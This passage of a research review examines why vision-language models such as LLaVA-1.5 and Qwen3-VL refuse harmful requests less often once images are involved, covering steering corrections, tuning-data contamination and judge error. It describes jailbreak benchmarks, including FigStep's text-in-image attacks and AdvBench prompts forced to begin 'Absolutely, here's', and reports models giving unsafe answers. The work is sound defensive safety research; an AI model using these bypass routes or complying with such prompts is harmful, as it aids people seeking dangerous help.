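Xu and colleagues also applied LLaVA's ordinary image training to a backbone that had received extra text safety training. The resulting model's refusal rate ranged from 3.1% for images of blood to 10.9% for images of guns. The extra safety training therefore did little to make the model refuse images overall, although the experiment didn't vary the amount of that training for each kind of content.

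### One correction for every topic

If the mere presence of an image causes the loss of refusals, a correction that is the same for every topic should restore most of them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Liu, Shang and colleagues estimated the main direction in which a meaningless image moves the model's hidden states, then applied the same reversal to every request. Unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 5.4%. Covering the original pictures with random noise had only lowered the rate to 57.2%, so what the pictures showed mattered little.

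The correction worked less well elsewhere. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5. On the 750 requests with matching pictures from Li and colleagues, harmful answers fell from 68.3% to 53.1%, but on FigStep they rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. Yang's own method brings image and word representations closer together in the first stage of training. With it, the rate was 52.0% on the 750 requests and 58.8% on FigStep, where it had been 59.0% without either method.

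The likely reason is that Li's requests state the harm in the text, while FigStep writes it inside the image. Both corrections seem to restore refusals that the text alone would have triggered, without making LLaVA much better at recognizing harm in an image. This limit may not apply to every model, since Yang's method cut ShareGPT4V's harmful answers on FigStep from 46.9% to 35.1%.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with a larger gap between image and word representations gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.78 when they measured the gap after the first training stage and 0.71 after fine-tuning. With only five models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so neither result is. *VLM-Guard* (2025) likewise attributes the loss to this gap, which it says blurs the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

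A request's wording also strongly affects refusal in newer models. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the same unsafe image with two versions of a request, one openly harmful and the other innocently worded. The two versions produced similar hidden states in most respects, but the openly harmful one moved the models much further toward refusal.

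The models also gave harmful parts of an image little weight. In the layers that control refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to the text, while harmful parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image usually has many more pieces than a sentence has words. The text figure also comes from requests the models refused, while the image figure comes from requests they failed to refuse.

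Xiao and colleagues then took the difference between hidden states for text requests the model refused and image requests it did not refuse, refined it, and added it to every input. On SIUO, a benchmark of harmless-looking text and images that are dangerous together, the share of Qwen3-VL's answers that were unsafe fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more requests of every kind.

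None of these topic-blind corrections has reported results for fraud, self-harm or privacy. To distinguish this explanation from training coverage, researchers could apply one correction to every request and compare each harm's refusal rate with the backbone's. Every harm should return to roughly the backbone's rate if images are the whole problem, but poorly covered harms should stay further below it if coverage matters.

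Even a perfect correction would leave some losses unexplained, since Qi and colleagues found differences between harms on a test that contained no images.

### Harms that are hard to picture

Refusal loss may look smaller for some harms only because the model didn't understand the request. A pyramid scheme, for example, is harder to show in a picture than a weapon. A model that misreads a picture of economic harm may give a useless answer, which a benchmark then counts as safe.

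Such misunderstandings are common. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that some models misread the image, merely described it, or gave answers with too little detail to be harmful. Röttger and colleagues counted 28.5% of the open models' answers in *MSTS* as safe by accident. When a user said they planned to eat what was in a photograph of dishwasher tablets, xGen-MM asked for more details about the food.

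A low rate of unsafe answers can therefore hide very different behavior. When Röttger and colleagues tested 200 of their requests in several languages, MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave unsafe answers 3% of the time in both English and Arabic. But 5% of its English answers were safe by accident, compared with 82% of its Arabic ones. One can correct for this by leaving out the accidental answers:

corrected unsafe rate = unsafe / (unsafe + safe answers that recognize the danger)

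The corrected rate is about 3% in English, or 3 / (3 + 92), and about 17% in Arabic, or 3 / (3 + 15). The same correction could change the ranking of harms, but Röttger and colleagues don't report accidental safety for each hazard.

MM-SafetyBench presents each harm both as a generated picture and as a written phrase, which allows a rough test of whether the differences arise because some harms are harder to draw. With pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 20% of requests about physical harm and 20% of those about fraud, although fraud should be harder to draw. With written phrases, the rates rose to 60% for physical harm and 73% for fraud. The model apparently missed much of the meaning in both sets of pictures.

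Economic harm scored 4% with pictures and 15% with written phrases. Even when the model could read the subject, economic harm still scored lowest of the eight scenarios that share a scoring rule, so its low score can't be mainly because the subject is hard to draw.

Trouble recognizing what is in a picture can also make a model look less safe. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 innocently worded requests that Qwen3-VL had answered unsafely. In 37% of these failures, the model seemed to miss the danger. For example, a user sent a picture of a woman holding a gun and asked how to communicate clearly under pressure, and the model offered ordinary speaking tips. The benchmark counted this as unsafe because the answer ignored the gun, whereas MM-SafetyBench would usually count an answer that missed the subject as safe. In the other 63%, Qwen3-VL responded to the dangerous element but didn't treat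 it as a safety problem, so better image recognition wouldn't have prevented those failures.

Xu and colleagues report that their repair fails mainly on images with hard-to-notice objects, bloody images, and images that the model can't caption correctly. Hard-to-notice objects fit this explanation, but blood may not, because the backbone rarely refused requests involving blood even when a caption described it.

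This explanation also cannot account for the losses in Li's experiment, where the text stated the whole request. Even a blank image produced most of the differences between harms in LLaVA-1.5.

Researchers could ask a model what each image shows and keep only the requests where it answers correctly. This should remove most of the differences between harms that are caused by unclear pictures and leave those caused by uneven safety training.

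### Harmful examples in the tuning data

Zong and colleagues used Llama-Guard to search LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data for harmful content, and it flagged 247 examples, or about one in 2,700. It probably missed others. The flagged examples included an erotic role play, a song in Serbian about taking drugs, insults aimed at religious groups and public figures, and prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. A model trained on such answers might learn to give similar ones.

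The researchers removed the flagged examples and retrained LLaVA. The table shows attack success rates on XSTest's 200 unsafe questions, asked without images. The last column gives the share of the refusal loss that retraining reversed.

| Model | Backbone | Original LLaVA | Retrained LLaVA | Loss reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all weights trained | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 24% |
| 7B, LoRA | 9.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% | 44% |
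| 13B, all weights trained | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% | 78% |
| 13B, LoRA | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 44% |

The 78% is based on only seven answers, so a larger test gives a steadier estimate. On AdvBench's roughly 500 instructions, each with an added order to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", the retraining reversed between 44% and 59% of the loss in all four models. Lee and colleagues also found a large loss even when they removed unsafe examples from LLaVA's data before training. Harmful examples probably cause part of the damage, but ordinary ones cause much of the rest.

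The measured benefit of removing the examples also depends on the judge. For the fully trained 7B model on plain AdvBench instructions, removing them lowered the attack success rate from 6.5% to 5.8% when success was judged by the absence of refusal phrases, but raised it from 6.9% to 9.4% when Llama-Guard was the judge. On FigStep, the rate fell from 88.8% to 72.6% with Llama-Guard as the judge.

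The harmful examples don't match the categories where refusal fell most. Zong and colleagues mention sexual content, insults and drugs, while Qi and colleagues found that refusal was weakest for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. The closest match is an article attacking Christmas that turns into an attack on Donald Trump and his supporters, but that is very different from campaign material. Refusal was also weak in the same four categories after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, which are separate text datasets.

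This mismatch isn't conclusive, because Zong and colleagues don't count the flagged examples by topic. Llama-Guard may also detect harmful content more easily in some topics than in others. It classified LLaVA's fake product review as safe, so it could have missed training examples about deception. Prompts that trick a model out of refusing could also weaken refusals in every category at once.

Some of LLaVA-1.5's tuning data may not have been new to the model. The data include ShareGPT conversations, and the model's backbone, Vicuna, had already been trained on ShareGPT.

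A direct test would be to remove the harmful examples on one topic, such as sex, and change nothing else. If those examples caused the loss, refusal of sexual requests should recover more than refusal of requests about fraud. The training-coverage explanation predicts no such difference, since the backbone's safety training would be the same in both runs.

### Differences made by scoring

Part of the pattern comes from the rules for counting an answer as unsafe. For example, MM-SafetyBench requires medical, legal and financial answers to include a disclaimer, which probably explains much of why LLaVA's unsafe rates for professional advice were already so high without an image. Those rates are little evidence of how readily the model would help with serious harm.

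Even under a single rule, a judge can create differences between harms. Suppose that a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If h is the true share of harmful answers,

measured rate = s × h + f × (1 − h)

If s and f are the same for the backbone and the vision-language model, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured loss = (s − f) × true loss

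Suppose the true loss is 30 points for both violence and fraud, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers about each. If it catches 90% of harmful answers about violence but only 50% of those about fraud, the measured losses are 25.5 and 13.5 points. The loss for violence would look almost twice as large, although the true losses are equal. These figures are invented, but judges do make errors of this size.

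Röttger and colleagues tested eight automated judges on 4,000 answers that people had already labeled, about 4.6% of them as unsafe. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged 68% of the unsafe answers, but only 53% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o flagged 91% of the unsafe answers, but just 19% of its flags were correct. Llama-Guard-3 flagged 20% of them, with 55% of its flags correct. These figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about 22% of the same 4,000 answers, and Llama-Guard-3 less than 2%.

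Judging whether a request is harmful is also difficult. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) reports that GPT-4V labeled 36.1% of unsafe inputs as safe and 59.9% of harmless ones as unsafe. If a judge of answers had those error rates, its s − f would be only 0.04, and a 30-point loss would show up as about one point. GPT-4 did better on other material, where a member of Zong's team checked 100 of its safe or unsafe labels and agreed with 81.

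The instructions given to the model under test can matter as much as the judge. When *VLSU* (Palaskar et al., 2026) changed the framing of its instructions to Gemini 1.5, the model's refusal rate fell from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe content and even further, from 62.4% to 10.4%, on borderline content. Two benchmarks with different instructions could therefore report different refusal rates for the same harm, even if they used the same model, images and judge.

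Scoring is a weaker explanation for differences within a single study. Li and colleagues used the same judge for all five harms, so different scoring rules can't explain why refusal fell least for self-harm. The judge could still have been less accurate on some harms than on others.

Researchers could test this explanation without rerunning any model by having people relabel the saved answers from a backbone and its vision-language model. The labelers would apply one definition of harm to every category and would not know which model wrote each answer. Relabeling should shrink the gaps between categories that come from scoring, but not those that come from uneven safety training.
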